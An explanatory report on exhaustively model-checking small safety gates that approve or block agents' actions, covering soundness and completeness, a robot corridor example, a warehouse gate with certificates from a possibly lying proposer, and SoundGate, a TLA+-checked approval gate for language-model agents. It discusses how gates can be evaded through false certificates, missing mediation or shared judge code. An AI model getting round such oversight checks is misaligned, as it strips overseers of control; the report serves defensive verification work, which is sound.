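# Exhaustive model checking of small safety gates for multi-agent systems

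## What it means to check a gate in every reachable state

A safety gate is a small program that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. The agent may be a warehouse robot about to drive into the next aisle or a language model about to send a payment. When several agents share a space, a budget or a set of permissions, the gate is often the only component that compares their requests, and a mistake in it can allow two actions that are reasonable individually but conflict with each other.

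Exhaustive model checking looks for such mistakes without sampling. An engineer describes the gate and its surroundings as a model with finitely many states. A computer then visits every state the model can reach and checks the gate's response to every action an agent could propose there. Ordinary testing covers the situations that somebody thought of or that a random generator produced. Because an exhaustive check covers them all, its result holds for the whole model, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model describes that system correctly.

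### Where the method comes from

Verifying a program once meant constructing a mathematical proof about it by hand, which was slow and rarely succeeded on large programs. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes the alternative from the early 1980s. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, proposed that a computer search the finite graph of a system's states for violations of a formal specification. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes the 1981 claim that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems". Many colleagues thought the idea could not work well in practice, but chip designers later came to rely on it.

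The theory of gates has a separate origin in computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines an execution monitor as a mechanism that can only watch another program's steps and halt that program before a violation, and shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that a run breaks at some definite step, after which nothing can repair the violation. For example, a monitor with two internal states (no file read yet, file read) can enforce "Send no message after reading a file". It cannot enforce "Every customer who pays receives the service", because at any given moment the seller might still deliver. A monitor can also limit how many execution steps an agent waits for a resource, but not how many seconds, because halting the program does not stop time from passing. Schneider also observed that existing model checkers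 can analyse a policy written as an execution monitor, which is the combination this report examines.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much more ambitious version, in which no output of an AI system reaches the world until a verifier has approved it using a mathematical model of the world and a written safety specification. Dalrymple (2024) calls the approving component a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The gatekeeper would itself be built from AI models and would work with bounds on probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Dalrymple had power grids and clinical trials in mind for it. By May 2026 the programme had changed course. In its second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow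 less likely and puts the effort into verification tools and societal resilience.

The gates that can be checked exhaustively today are a modest version of that proposal. Dalrymple and Skalse's paper ranks verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and specifications from 0 to 7. A full check of a small gate would rank about 9 as a verifier, but its specification would rank only 3, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

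### States, steps and the two properties

A state is everything the model records about the system at one moment, including where each robot stands, how much of a quota remains, which approvals are pending, and whatever the gate itself must store. A transition is a step from one state to the next, caused either by an agent's action or by a change in the environment, such as a door closing or a credential expiring. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed transitions leads to it from the starting state. The specification is the written rule defining which states or actions are unsafe. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state.

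Write next(s, a) for the state that results if action a takes effect in state s, safe(s) for the specification's verdict on a state, and admit(s, a) for the gate's answer. A blocked action leaves the state as it was. With "⇒" for "implies", the two properties of interest are these, for every reachable state s and every action a that an agent can propose there:

- Soundness: admit(s, a) ⇒ safe(next(s, a))
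- Completeness: safe(next(s, a)) ⇒ admit(s, a)

A gate is sound if it blocks every unsafe action and complete if it allows every safe one, so a gate with both properties allows exactly the safe actions.

Which states are reachable depends on the gate. A gate that blocks more actions makes fewer states reachable, and a gate that wrongly admits an action makes states reachable that a correct gate would have excluded. This dependence is harmless. If a gate is correct in every state it makes reachable, it admits exactly the safe steps from the start state, then from each state one step away, and so on, so its reachable states are exactly those that safe steps can reach. The search can therefore follow the gate's own decisions and doesn't need a list of states drawn up in advance.

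Soundness is easier to check than completeness. If the starting state is safe and only admitted actions change the state, a sound gate keeps every reachable state safe. Conversely, if every reachable state is safe, the gate is sound, because every admitted action leads to a reachable state. A search can therefore establish soundness by confirming that no state it visits is unsafe. Completeness takes extra work because a blocked action produces no transition, so the search may never visit the state the action would have led to. The checking program has to compute that state separately to judge the refusal.

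*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of gates for tool-using language-model agents, uses "sound" in nearly the same sense and calls the counterpart of completeness "transparency". A transparent gate alters nothing as long as everything the agent proposes complies with the policy. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to determine which histories are still acceptable. The proof also shows how to build such a gate, which tracks the history and refuses exactly those steps that would make it unacceptable.

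Ray's result and the two formulas above assume that the gate has the true facts. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that handles email and payments. Its gate can calculate whether the daily total sent to any one recipient exceeds a cap, but a classifier has to judge whether an email contains personal information, and classifiers err. An exhaustive check of the gate would show whether it enforces the cap, but not how often the classifier is wrong.

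Both formulas also look only one step ahead, which isn't enough for some systems. A vehicle speeding towards a wall can be safe at the next instant but already unable to stop in time. A gate for such a system, called a shield, has to block every action after which nothing could guarantee safety.

### The search, step by step

States and transitions form a directed graph. Tripakis (2019) points out in lecture notes on verification that any algorithm that explores all the nodes of a graph will therefore explore all the reachable states of a system. The usual choice is breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of states still to examine and a set of states already found.

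1. Put the starting state into the queue and into the visited set.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and call it s.
3. For each action a that an agent could propose in s, compute next(s, a) and the gate's answer, and compare the answer with the specification. An admitted action with an unsafe result breaks soundness. A blocked action with a safe result breaks completeness.
4. If the gate admits a, next(s, a) is a successor of s. If the visited set does not yet contain it, add it to the set and to the back of the queue, with a note of the state and action that led there. Do the same for any step the environment can take from s.
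5. Return to step 2. When the queue is empty, stop.

The search ends because the model has finitely many states and each enters the queue at most once. It also finds every reachable state, because each lies some number of steps from the start, and once the search has handled all the states at one distance, the queue holds all the new states at the next distance.

Using the notes from step 4, the program can trace back from an unsafe state and print the whole sequence of steps that led to it, which is called a counterexample. Breadth-first search reaches nearer states first, so the first unsafe state it finds comes with a shortest possible counterexample. According to Clarke and Emerson's lecture, some engineers use model checking only for its counterexamples.

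TLC is a widely used program of this type. It searches descriptions written in TLA+, a language in which an engineer defines the starting states and permitted steps with logical formulas. Yu, Manolios and Lamport introduced TLC in 1999 in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*. By then, engineers had used it to find errors in the design for keeping memory consistent across the processors of a new Compaq computer.

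### Two robots in a corridor

The following example is small enough to check by hand. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3. Robot A starts in cell 1 and robot B in cell 2. On each turn, one robot proposes a move to an adjacent cell, and the model allows it to be either robot. A state is a pair giving A's cell and then B's, so the initial state is (1, 2). Under the specification, a state is unsafe if both robots occupy the same cell. The gate being checked allows a move if and only if the target cell is free.

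The queue begins with only (1, 2), where three proposals are possible. A can propose cell 2 and B can propose cell 1, but the gate blocks both because those cells are occupied. B can also propose cell 3, which is free, so (1, 3) joins the queue. From (1, 3), either robot can safely move to the middle. B's move leads back to (1, 2), which the search has already visited, and A's move leads to (2, 3), which is new. From (2, 3), A can step back to cell 1, which returns to (1, 3), and the other two proposals would cause a collision. The queue is now empty, so the search stops.

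| State (A, B) | Proposed move | Resulting state | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A to 2 | (2, 2) | unsafe |
| (1, 2) | B to 1 | (1, 1) | unsafe |
| (1, 2) | B to 3 | (1, 3) | safe |
| (1, 3) | A to 2 | (2, 3) | safe |
| (1, 3) | B to 2 | (1, 2) | safe |
| (2, 3) | A to 1 | (1, 3) | safe |
| (2, 3) | A to 3 | (3, 3) | unsafe |
| (2, 3) | B to 2 | (2, 2) | unsafe |

That makes eight moves, four safe and four unsafe, and the gate classifies all eight correctly. There are six ways to place two robots in three cells without a collision, but only three are reachable. The other three, (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), would require the robots to switch order, and the corridor has no room for them to pass each other.

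The check's result depends on the starting state because the check skips unreachable placements. A different gate, which blocks any move that doesn't leave A to the left of B, agrees with the first gate on all eight moves in the table, and the check finds it sound and complete. But if the robots start in the opposite order, at (2, 1), the same gate blocks A from moving to cell 3, which is a safe move.

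The example is also weak because the original gate and the specification are almost the same line of code. "The target cell is free" and "the robots will not share a cell" are equivalent here, and comparing a rule with a copy of itself can catch little beyond a typing error. Such a check can find more errors when the gate computes its answer differently, for example from a table of reserved cells that it updates after every move, while the specification uses only the robots' positions.

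### Three faulty gates

We now replace the correct gate with each of three bad ones in turn. The counts below assume that the search continues after a collision and that collided robots can drive apart again. A practical checker would normally stop at the first violation.

| Gate | Reachable states | Moves examined | Unsafe moves admitted | Safe moves blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gate | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
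| Blocks everything | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Admits everything | 9 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Checks only robot B | 9 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

The gate that blocks every move is sound, because it never admits an unsafe one. A check of soundness alone would pass it after visiting a single state, but that verdict is vacuous, since it holds only because nothing useful can happen in the model. Schneider noted that ruling out further behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, even if it permits nothing. Ray finds the same problem in statistical guarantees for language-model gates, where a rule that blocks every action can satisfy the certificate. A completeness check exposes the problem, because B can safely move to cell 3 in the starting state and the gate refuses the move.

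A gate that admits every move is complete, because it blocks no safe move, but it is not sound. The shortest counterexample is a single step in which A drives into cell 2. All nine placements become reachable, including those in which the robots have swapped places by passing through each other.

The gate that checks only robot B is the most realistic of the three, since a programmer could easily write the test for one robot and forget the other. It checks B's moves correctly in all nine states, so a tester who tried only B's moves would find no fault. But it allows all of A's moves without checking them. From the start, A can enter cell 2 and collide with B, and the robots can then separate in either order and collide in cells 1 and 3 too. The gate is complete but unsound, and it allows four of the eight unsafe moves.

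### Errors in the checker and in the model

"Sound" and "complete" also describe the checking program, but with different meanings from those used for gates. A checking program is sound if it never passes a model that contains a violation, and complete if it never reports a violation that the model does not contain. A sound checker can find that a gate is unsound, and an unsound checker can pass a gate that lets everything through.

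Even a good checker may sacrifice slight soundness to save memory. *TLC Model Checker*, which describes the program's internals, explains that TLC's visited set stores a short hash of each state, called a fingerprint, instead of the state itself. If two different states share a fingerprint, the search treats the later one as already visited and never explores it or any states reachable only through it. TLC prints an estimate of the probability of such a collision with its results, which prompted McCauliff (2019) to ask on the users' forum, in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, whether to worry about it. The risk is hardly a concern for small gates, but strictly speaking, TLC checks every reachable state only if no collision occurs.

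Even a flawless search can give a wrong result if the model is wrong. Clarke and colleagues note that engineers can generate exact models of hardware fairly directly from the circuit design, but that extracting a model from software is harder and requires assumptions about what the programming language means. Errors in a model can produce false counterexamples, which *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a study of the protocols through which AI agents communicate, labels separately. An omission from the model can also hide a real fault, which is more dangerous. The usual defence is a conformance test, which runs the deployed code and the checked model on the same inputs and compares them step by step.

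Every gate depends on complete mediation, the assumption that every action with an effect passes through the gate. For example, Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and some of those may lie deep inside the program. A model in which agents act only through the gate has complete mediation built in, so even an exhaustive search of that model cannot test the assumption.

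Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step and a run of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. Many model errors will do no harm, so the actual probability may be higher, but a proof about the model cannot raise the bound.

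### Three ways to keep the model finite

Real systems rarely have a finite number of states. Agents can join, balances can grow and runs can go on indefinitely, so the engineer sets bounds, and each kind of bound leaves different behavior unchecked.

A bound on agents or objects fixes how many robots, accounts or files the model contains. A fault that needs three agents will not show up in a model with two, but a larger model is not always a better test. Adding a third robot to the three-cell corridor fills every cell. The model then has one reachable state and four possible moves, all unsafe, so the gate that blocks everything now passes as both sound and complete.

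The range of values needs a bound too. A model of a payments gate with a cap of 10,000 might use a cap of 3, which is enough to check amounts below, at and above the cap. But if the deployed code stores its running total in a field that wraps round to zero after 255, a model whose totals stop at 10 will never reach the fault.

Finally, the engineer can limit the length of a run by stopping the search after k steps, even if states remain in the queue. In the corridor, a search stopped after one step visits (1, 2) and (1, 3) but not (2, 3), where two of the four unsafe moves arise. The search would therefore miss a gate failure that occurs only there. Clarke and colleagues describe how hardware engineers use this technique, called bounded model checking, to find faults in circuits too large to search completely. It is a proof only if k is at least the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest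 paths between any two states, which is 2 for the corridor. For large systems, the diameter is hard to compute.

Limiting the number of agents and values still lets the checker empty its queue of unexplored states, so the verdict covers runs of any length in a system of that size. A limit on run length restricts the verdict to runs within that limit. Practitioners generally expect most faults to show up in small models, and they choose the limits by judgement. Proving a result for every size requires a different argument, such as an inductive invariant (a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves) or a cutoff (a size beyond which no new violation can appear).

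### Why the number of states explodes

Bounds have to be tight because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in k states, two agents have up to k × k joint states, and n agents have up to kⁿ. In a warehouse of 100 cells, one robot has 100 positions, two have 10,000 joint positions, three have a million and five have ten billion. A program that handled a million states a second would need just under three hours for five robots, about twelve days for six and more than three centuries for eight. Data has the same effect. Clarke and colleagues point out that a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states.

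The formula gives an upper bound, and the reachable states can be far fewer. In a corridor of ten cells, five robots have 100,000 joint positions, of which 30,240 are free of collisions. Since the robots can never change order, only 252 of those are reachable under a correct gate. Symmetry can shrink the model further. If the robots are interchangeable, the checker can merge placements that differ only in which robot is which. In 2009, Clarke and his co-authors estimated that enumerating states one by one could handle about a million states. By then, methods that represent whole sets of states by compact formulas had handled some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states, whose structure was regular enough to compress.

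By the same arithmetic, a large state count can reflect very little checking. If the three-cell corridor also has a ten-bit clock that ticks on its own and that the gate never reads, the three reachable states become 3,072. The checker then examines 8,192 proposals, but these are the same eight decisions, each repeated 1,024 times.

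## A 31-line gate for two warehouse robots, an island and a shared orchard

Fabio Rovai of the Tesseract Academy, a British company, built a gate for two simulated warehouse robots. It is somewhat larger than the corridor example but still small enough to recount by hand. Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* reports that the gate decided correctly on all 1,176 actions the robots could propose. Rovai also ran it on two published test environments, an island with water at its edges and an orchard that several agents share. He advises developers to "verify the gate, not the agent", since the gate can stay simple however capable the agent becomes.

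### Two robots, one battery and a hazard

The robots move on a 3 × 3 grid and draw on one shared battery budget. One of the nine cells is a hazard from which a robot cannot recover. The specification consists of three invariants:

- The robots never share a cell.
- Neither robot enters the hazard cell.
- The battery never falls below zero.

On each turn, a separate program called the proposer suggests a joint action, meaning one instruction for each robot. The proposer can be anything, including a neural network that nobody trusts. Along with the action it submits a certificate, which names the state that the action will supposedly produce and asserts that this state is safe. The gate then makes two checks:

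1. It computes the next state itself from the current state and the joint action, and compares the result with the state named in the certificate. If they differ, it blocks the action.
2. It tests the state it has computed against the three invariants. If any of them fails, it blocks the action.

If c is the state named in the certificate, the rule in the notation used earlier is

admit(s, a, c) ⇔ c = next(s, a) and safe(next(s, a)).

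Suppose robot A is next to the hazard and the proposer proposes moving it in. If the certificate correctly gives A's next position as the hazard cell, the gate rejects the action when it checks the invariants, even if the certificate also labels the state safe. If the certificate incorrectly gives A's next position as its current cell, the gate rejects the action when it compares the states.

| Measure | Result |
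|---|---|
| Reachable states | 96 |
| Joint actions examined | 1,176 |
| Unsafe actions blocked | 672 of 672 |
| Safe actions admitted | 504 of 504 |
| Unsafe actions blocked when the proposer lies | 672 of 672 |
| Time per check | 0.36 microseconds |
| Length of the trusted code | 31 lines |

At that speed the gate makes all 1,176 decisions in less than half a millisecond, so it could easily check every action of a running system. Tesseract Academy calls all 1,176 proposals "transitions", although only the 504 admitted ones take effect.

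It also says that 57 per cent of transitions (672 of 1,176) would end in an unsafe state without the gate. That figure doesn't predict how often ungated robots would fail. It counts every possible action once, whether or not a sensible proposer would choose it. It also counts only actions that start from states the gate has kept safe, and robots without a gate would soon be in other states.

### What the certificate adds

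The gate computes the next state and tests it without using the certificate. If Rovai deleted the comparison of states, the remaining test would admit exactly the safe actions, so the comparison can only make the gate refuse more actions.

The gate is therefore sound whatever the certificate contains, but it is complete only when the certificate is correct. It blocks a safe action if the certificate names the wrong next state, so the score of 504 out of 504 applies to a proposer that always predicts the next state correctly. If a neural network chose a safe move but miscounted the remaining battery, the gate would refuse the move. A designer might prefer this to admitting every safe action, because a wrong prediction is a sign that the proposer and the gate model the warehouse differently.

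The trial with a lying proposer rules out one plausible bug, in which the gate tests the state named in the certificate instead of the one it has computed. Such a gate would make no errors with honest certificates, but a lying proposer could get all 672 unsafe actions past it.

Certificates of this kind come from proof-carrying code, in which a downloaded program includes a proof about its behaviour that the recipient's computer can check. Istenes and Kozsik contrast this with the more common certificate that only identifies the program's supplier, which gives no protection against the supplier's honest mistakes. A proof is worth attaching when it is hard to find and easy to check. Tesseract Academy appeals to the same asymmetry, since finding a safe action may take a search while checking one takes a few comparisons. That asymmetry exists in the warehouse with or without certificates.

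A certificate would save the gate significant computation under a more demanding specification. For example, if both robots always had to keep enough battery to reach a charger, the proposer could attach a route to a charger for each robot, and the gate would check the routes step by step instead of searching for them.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) attaches a different sort of evidence. Publishing data externally may appear as a shell command in one agent system and as a tool call in another. Wang wants consistent answers across systems about which action was authorised, on whose authority and with what approval, and what evidence remains afterwards. These answers would not tell a gate whether the result of an action is safe, but the problem matters for complete mediation, because a gate that recognised only the shell command would miss the tool call.

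### Recounting the 96 states

At first, 96 states seems too few. Two robots can occupy the eight safe cells in 8 × 7 = 56 ways without colliding, and a state also has to record the battery level. If every placement could occur with just two battery levels, there would already be 112 states.

Rovai's description doesn't give the hazard's position, the robots' starting positions, the battery's capacity or the amount of charge a move uses. One simple set of assumptions reproduces all the published totals, so the program probably uses it. Under these assumptions, the hazard is in the centre, and the robots start in opposite corners with six units of battery. Each move by one robot uses one unit, and waiting uses none. Both robots act at the same time, and neither can propose to leave the grid. A robot in a corner has three options, to wait or to move to either neighbouring cell. A robot in the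 middle of a side has four, one of which is to enter the hazard.

| Battery left | Reachable states | Joint actions | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 109 | 75 | 34 |
| 3 | 16 | 192 | 128 | 64 |
| 2 | 15 | 191 | 125 | 66 |
| 1 | 28 | 336 | 108 | 228 |
| 0 | 23 | 291 | 23 | 268 |
| Total | 96 | 1,176 | 504 | 672 |

The table shows why there are so few states. Each battery level corresponds to a set number of moves, which limits where the robots can be. With six units left they must still be in their starting corners, and with five left exactly one of them has moved one cell. The robots can reach 51 of the 56 placements at some point in a run, but each placement occurs at only a few battery levels.

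Most of the unsafe actions behind the 57 per cent figure are attempts to move without enough charge. Of the 672 unsafe actions, 436 would use more charge than the battery has left, including 268 attempts to drive when it is already empty. Another 172 would send a robot into the hazard with enough charge to get there, and the remaining 64 are collisions elsewhere.

Nothing recharges the battery in this reconstruction, so after six moves both robots stop permanently. In each of the 23 final states, the only safe action is for both to wait. The gate allows this action, so the completeness check passes even though the robots can no longer do anything useful.

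The recount also exposes a gap in the specification. All three invariants apply only to the state after a joint action, not to the movement that produced it. If two robots in neighbouring cells swap places, they end up in separate safe cells, so the gate allows the move, even though they would crash head-on in a real aisle. Under the assumptions above, the published totals can be reproduced only if the model allows such swaps, because forbidding them leaves 90 reachable states instead of 96. If swaps are allowed, eight of the 504 admitted actions would be head-on crashes.

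An exhaustive check cannot find this fault, because the gate meets its specification. The corridor example did not have this problem only because one robot moved at a time. To exclude swaps, the specification needs a fourth rule that compares the robots' positions before and after each step.

### One definition of safety in two places

To score the gate's answers, the checking program needs a judge, a piece of code that decides whether each resulting state really is safe. How much the check establishes depends on what the judge bases that decision on.

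If the judge calls the same two functions as the gate, next and safe, then for honest certificates the check compares safe(next(s, a)) with itself. The two sides must agree, no matter how many states the check covers. A perfect score would show only that the gate calls the functions in the right order and acts on the result.

If the programmer mistypes the hazard's coordinates and places it in a corner, the gate will let robots drive through the real hazard in the centre. The judge uses the same wrong coordinates, so it classifies those moves as safe, and the report still shows every unsafe action blocked and every safe one admitted. The same happens if the function that computes the next state doesn't subtract the battery power used by the second robot's move.

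Rovai's description leaves unclear whether the judge has its own definitions of next and safe, but it may not. The same 31 lines run on the warehouse, the island and the orchard, so they are very unlikely to contain the rules of any of them. The gate presumably receives next and safe from outside, and the easiest way to write a judge is to call those two functions again. If the program works this way, the trusted code is also longer than 31 lines, because an error in either function would let unsafe actions through.

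Sharing functions guarantees a perfect score, but not the totals of 96 states and 504 safe actions, which a misplaced hazard or a forgotten battery charge would normally change. A hand count from the prose description gives the same totals, which suggests that the warehouse code follows a sensible reading of its rules. This evidence is limited because the hand count involved guessing several details and keeping the guesses that fit the totals.

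The judge would be better if it were written by a second programmer who had read the specification but not the gate's code. Developers can also run the checker on deliberately broken gates, as with SoundGate, to see whether it rejects them. This test exposes a judge that approves everything, but it doesn't catch a wrong coordinate that appears in both the gate and the judge.

Heath and Miller address the related problem of whether to trust the model checker itself. They have it write its "proof evidence" as a formally defined document, which a separate trusted program then checks. For the warehouse, this would remove any doubt about whether the search had skipped a state, but it would not correct the mistyped hazard, because the proof would still be based on the wrong map.

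### An island with somebody else's map

For his second test, Rovai used rules that other people had written. Island Navigation comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid puzzles by Leike, Martic and colleagues for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent has to cross an island to a goal cell without stepping into water. It can move in four directions, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It loses one point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The grid measures 8 × 6, according to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), and entering the water ends the episode.

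Rovai copied the map and the definition of safety from DeepMind's code. The gate admits a move only if the certificate states the destination, the gate confirms it, and the destination is not water. The agent can reach 21 cells and has four moves in each, for a total of 84 moves. The gate blocked all 10 moves that led into water and admitted the other 74. Because it blocks no safe move, every dry route to the goal stays open.

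Borrowing the map removes one source of error, since Rovai cannot have drawn the coastline to suit the gate. However, the published count of moves differs slightly from the original game. The total of exactly 21 × 4 must include four moves out of the goal cell, but Leike and colleagues end the episode when the agent gets there. The difference is harmless for a rule about water, but a conformance test would have revealed it. Tesseract Academy notes that DeepMind's own game engine runs in its setup, so such a test would be easy. Putting all 84 moves through that engine and comparing the results would provide the independent check that the warehouse may lack. The write-up reports no such comparison.

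Tesseract Academy presents the island as one of two multi-agent benchmarks, but the island has only one agent. Leike and colleagues list multi-agent problems among the topics they had to leave out.

The gate also solves an easier problem than the benchmark poses. DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the suite's code repository, describes the island as a test of whether an agent can respect a safety constraint "under unknown environment dynamics". The agent must avoid drowning while it is still learning what its actions do. Rovai's gate already has the complete map and the effect of every move.

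A learning agent has to discover the danger by trial, even with some help. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) added the distance to the nearest water to such an agent's observations. The agent learned to assign low values to cells at the water's edge, explored efficiently and eventually found an optimal route. A gate with a map does better from the first step. It makes sense to use an accurate map where one exists, but we can conclude little from this result about places without one.

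### An orchard that can die

Commons Harvest comes from Melting Pot, a suite of environments for studying how groups of agents behave. Several agents pick apples in a shared orchard, where an apple regrows only while another apple remains nearby. If an agent picks the last apple in a patch, the patch never regrows. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, they destroy the orchard. Rovai's specification forbids any harvest that would empty a patch.

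The exhaustive check covered what Tesseract Academy calls a bounded instance. The gate blocked all 447 patch-killing harvests and admitted all 1,857 safe ones. The size of the instance isn't given, but the check probably listed every apple in every filling of a 3 × 3 block. Nine cells that can each be full or empty have 2⁹ = 512 possible fillings, and each cell holds an apple in half of them. That gives 9 × 256 = 2,304 ways to choose a filling and then an apple to pick from it, which matches the total number of harvests checked (447 + 1,857 = 2,304).

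The figure of 447 supports the inference that the gate blocks any harvest that would newly leave a cell dead, meaning that neither the cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an apple. On a 3 × 3 block, this rule is equivalent to refusing any harvest that takes the last apple from one of the four overlapping 2 × 2 corner squares.

| Position of the apple | Number of such cells | Harvests blocked per cell | Total blocked |
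|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 56 | 224 |
| Centre | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| All positions | 9 | | 447 |

A corner apple belongs to one square and is the last apple there when the square's other three cells are empty. Each of the five cells outside the square can either hold an apple or be empty, which gives 2⁵ = 32 fillings. An apple in the middle of a side belongs to two squares. It is the last one in either square in 32 fillings, and in both at once in 8, so the gate blocks 32 + 32 − 8 = 56 harvests. The centre apple belongs to all four squares, and the same kind of counting gives 95 blocked harvests.

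If the check did list every filling, it did not consider which ones the agents could reach. Starting from a full block, gated agents never empty a square, and regrowth only adds apples, so they can reach only the 417 fillings that have an apple in every square. A search from a full block would have examined 2,036 harvests, of which 319 are unsafe. The other 268 harvests in the list start from fillings that such a search would never reach. Including them makes the verdict slightly stronger, because it then holds for any starting state, unlike the verdict on the corridor gate that failed when the robots began in the opposite order.

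A list of 2,304 harvests is too short to cover the agents' positions as well, so this part of the check seems to have considered one harvest at a time. That matters when two agents pick at once. If a square holds two apples, either agent can safely take one, but if both do, they kill the patch. A gate that checked both requests against the same orchard state would allow both, so it has to check one, update the state and then check the other. The warehouse gate avoids this problem by checking both robots' instructions as a single joint action.

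Tesseract Academy also simulated four greedy agents in an orchard of 36 cells, averaging the results over 20 runs. After 200 steps without a gate, all 36 cells were dead and no apples remained. With the gate, no cells were dead and about 10 apples remained.

Twenty runs are only a sample, but a short argument proves more than either the sample or the list. Neither an admitted harvest nor regrowth ever creates a dead cell. So if the orchard starts with no dead cells and the gate handles harvests one by one, the orchard will never contain any, whatever its size and however many agents are picking. "No cell is dead" is therefore an inductive invariant, and the simulation's count of zero was guaranteed unless the program had a bug.

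The published simulation results don't include the number of apples picked over 200 steps. That number would measure how much the agents gain from an orchard that survives, which the argument cannot show. A gate that refused every harvest would also leave no dead cells, and it would leave more apples on the trees. The completeness result makes it unlikely that Rovai's gate is that strict.

Unlike the island, the orchard also has no link to outside code. A component of Melting Pot's engine failed to build on Rovai's system, so he rewrote the rules himself. He calls the rewrite faithful, but he could not compare it step by step with the original engine.

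### The proof that is still missing

Tesseract Academy acknowledges that every guarantee holds only for a bounded model and that larger systems would need symbolic model checking, which handles whole sets of states as formulas. Rovai expects the gate to stay small in those systems. That is reasonable, since a gate for five robots would compare ten pairs of positions, which is still quick. The exhaustive check would grow faster than the gate, partly because five robots with five options each have up to 3,125 joint actions in every state.

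The code also lacks a machine-checked proof that the gate is correct. For a program this short, the central part of the proof would be brief. The gate admits an action only after checking that safe(next(s, a)) is true, so it is sound for any functions next and safe, and for a system of any size. With this proof, the count of 672 blocked actions would no longer be needed as evidence about the gate's logic. The proof would not show whether the two functions describe the real warehouse.

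Rovai leaves the proof to Tardygrada, a separate runtime for AI agents. Its core is written in C and is meant to bring the gate into production. Tesseract Academy received funding from Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, for a feasibility study of Tardygrada that runs from October to the end of December 2026. The announcement describes a different kind of checking, in which Tardygrada breaks an agent's output into logical statements and compares them with an ontology, a machine-readable model of the things and rules in a domain. The study will test whether this works on real documents at production speed.

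The project's introduction, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *tardygrada* (2026), likewise covers contradictions in documents, agents that claim work they haven't done, and tampered data. On 891 real documents, its contradiction detector scored an F1 of 0.58, where 1 means no missed contradictions and no false alarms. The warehouse gate appears in neither description.

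## SoundGate, an approval gate checked up to 75 million states

Sajjad Khan published SoundGate in July 2026 because approval pauses in widely used frameworks for language-model agents let some actions through while a person was still deciding. Unlike the warehouse gate, SoundGate has both a model and code, which Khan compared step by step, and a completed machine-checked proof that holds for any number of agents' actions.

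SoundGate records which actions people have approved, rejected or cancelled, and it answers each new request from that record without evaluating whether the action is a good idea. Its state contains only its own records, so there is less to get wrong than in the warehouse gate, which needed a model of cells, robots and a battery, any of which Rovai could have described wrongly.

### What the gate records and how it answers

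Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, such as sending an email or taking a payment, it submits a request to the gate. The request names a run, which is one execution of an agent that an operator can cancel as a whole. It also names a key, a label for the intended action within that run, which has to stay the same if the agent or its framework tries the action again. Finally, a flag shows whether the action needs a person's approval. The run and the key together form the action's identity, and the gate keeps five records:

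- released: identities that the gate has allowed to go ahead
- rejected: identities that a person has turned down
- pending: identities that the gate is holding until a person decides
- cancelled: runs that an operator has stopped
- closed: runs that have finished

When a request arrives, the gate goes through these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the run is cancelled or closed, refuse.
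2. If the identity is in the released record, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the identity is in the rejected record, refuse.
4. If the gate is already holding the identity, keep holding it.
5. If the flag asks for approval, add the identity to the pending record and hold it.
6. Otherwise, add the identity to the released record and let the action go ahead.

A person's approval moves a held identity from pending to released, and a rejection moves it to rejected. Cancelling a run marks it as cancelled and drops everything the gate was holding for it. Closing a run marks it as closed and erases the records of its individual actions, so the gate's memory doesn't grow forever.

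Suppose an agent requests a refund that needs approval. The gate holds the request at step 5. If the framework restarts and the agent asks again, the gate keeps holding the same request at step 4. A manager approves, the gate releases the refund, and the customer gets the money. If the framework restarts once more and repeats the request, the gate refuses it at step 2, so the customer doesn't get a second refund.

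Khan requires four properties of the gate:

- It never releases an action that needs approval until a person has decided.
- It never releases an action that a person has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- It never releases the same identity twice, although two runs may use the same key.
- It releases nothing more for a run once an operator has cancelled it.

All four are safety properties in Schneider's sense, since a gate can break them only by releasing something it should have held or refused.

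### Three exhaustive searches

Khan wrote the gate's rules in TLA+ and had TLC search every order in which submissions, decisions, cancellations and closures could arrive. All three searches of the final design ran to completion without finding a violation.

| Runs | Keys | Distinct states | Possible operations in each state | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 | 20 | 14,580 |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 | 42 | 33,782,994 |
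| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 | 56 | 4,189,091,256 |

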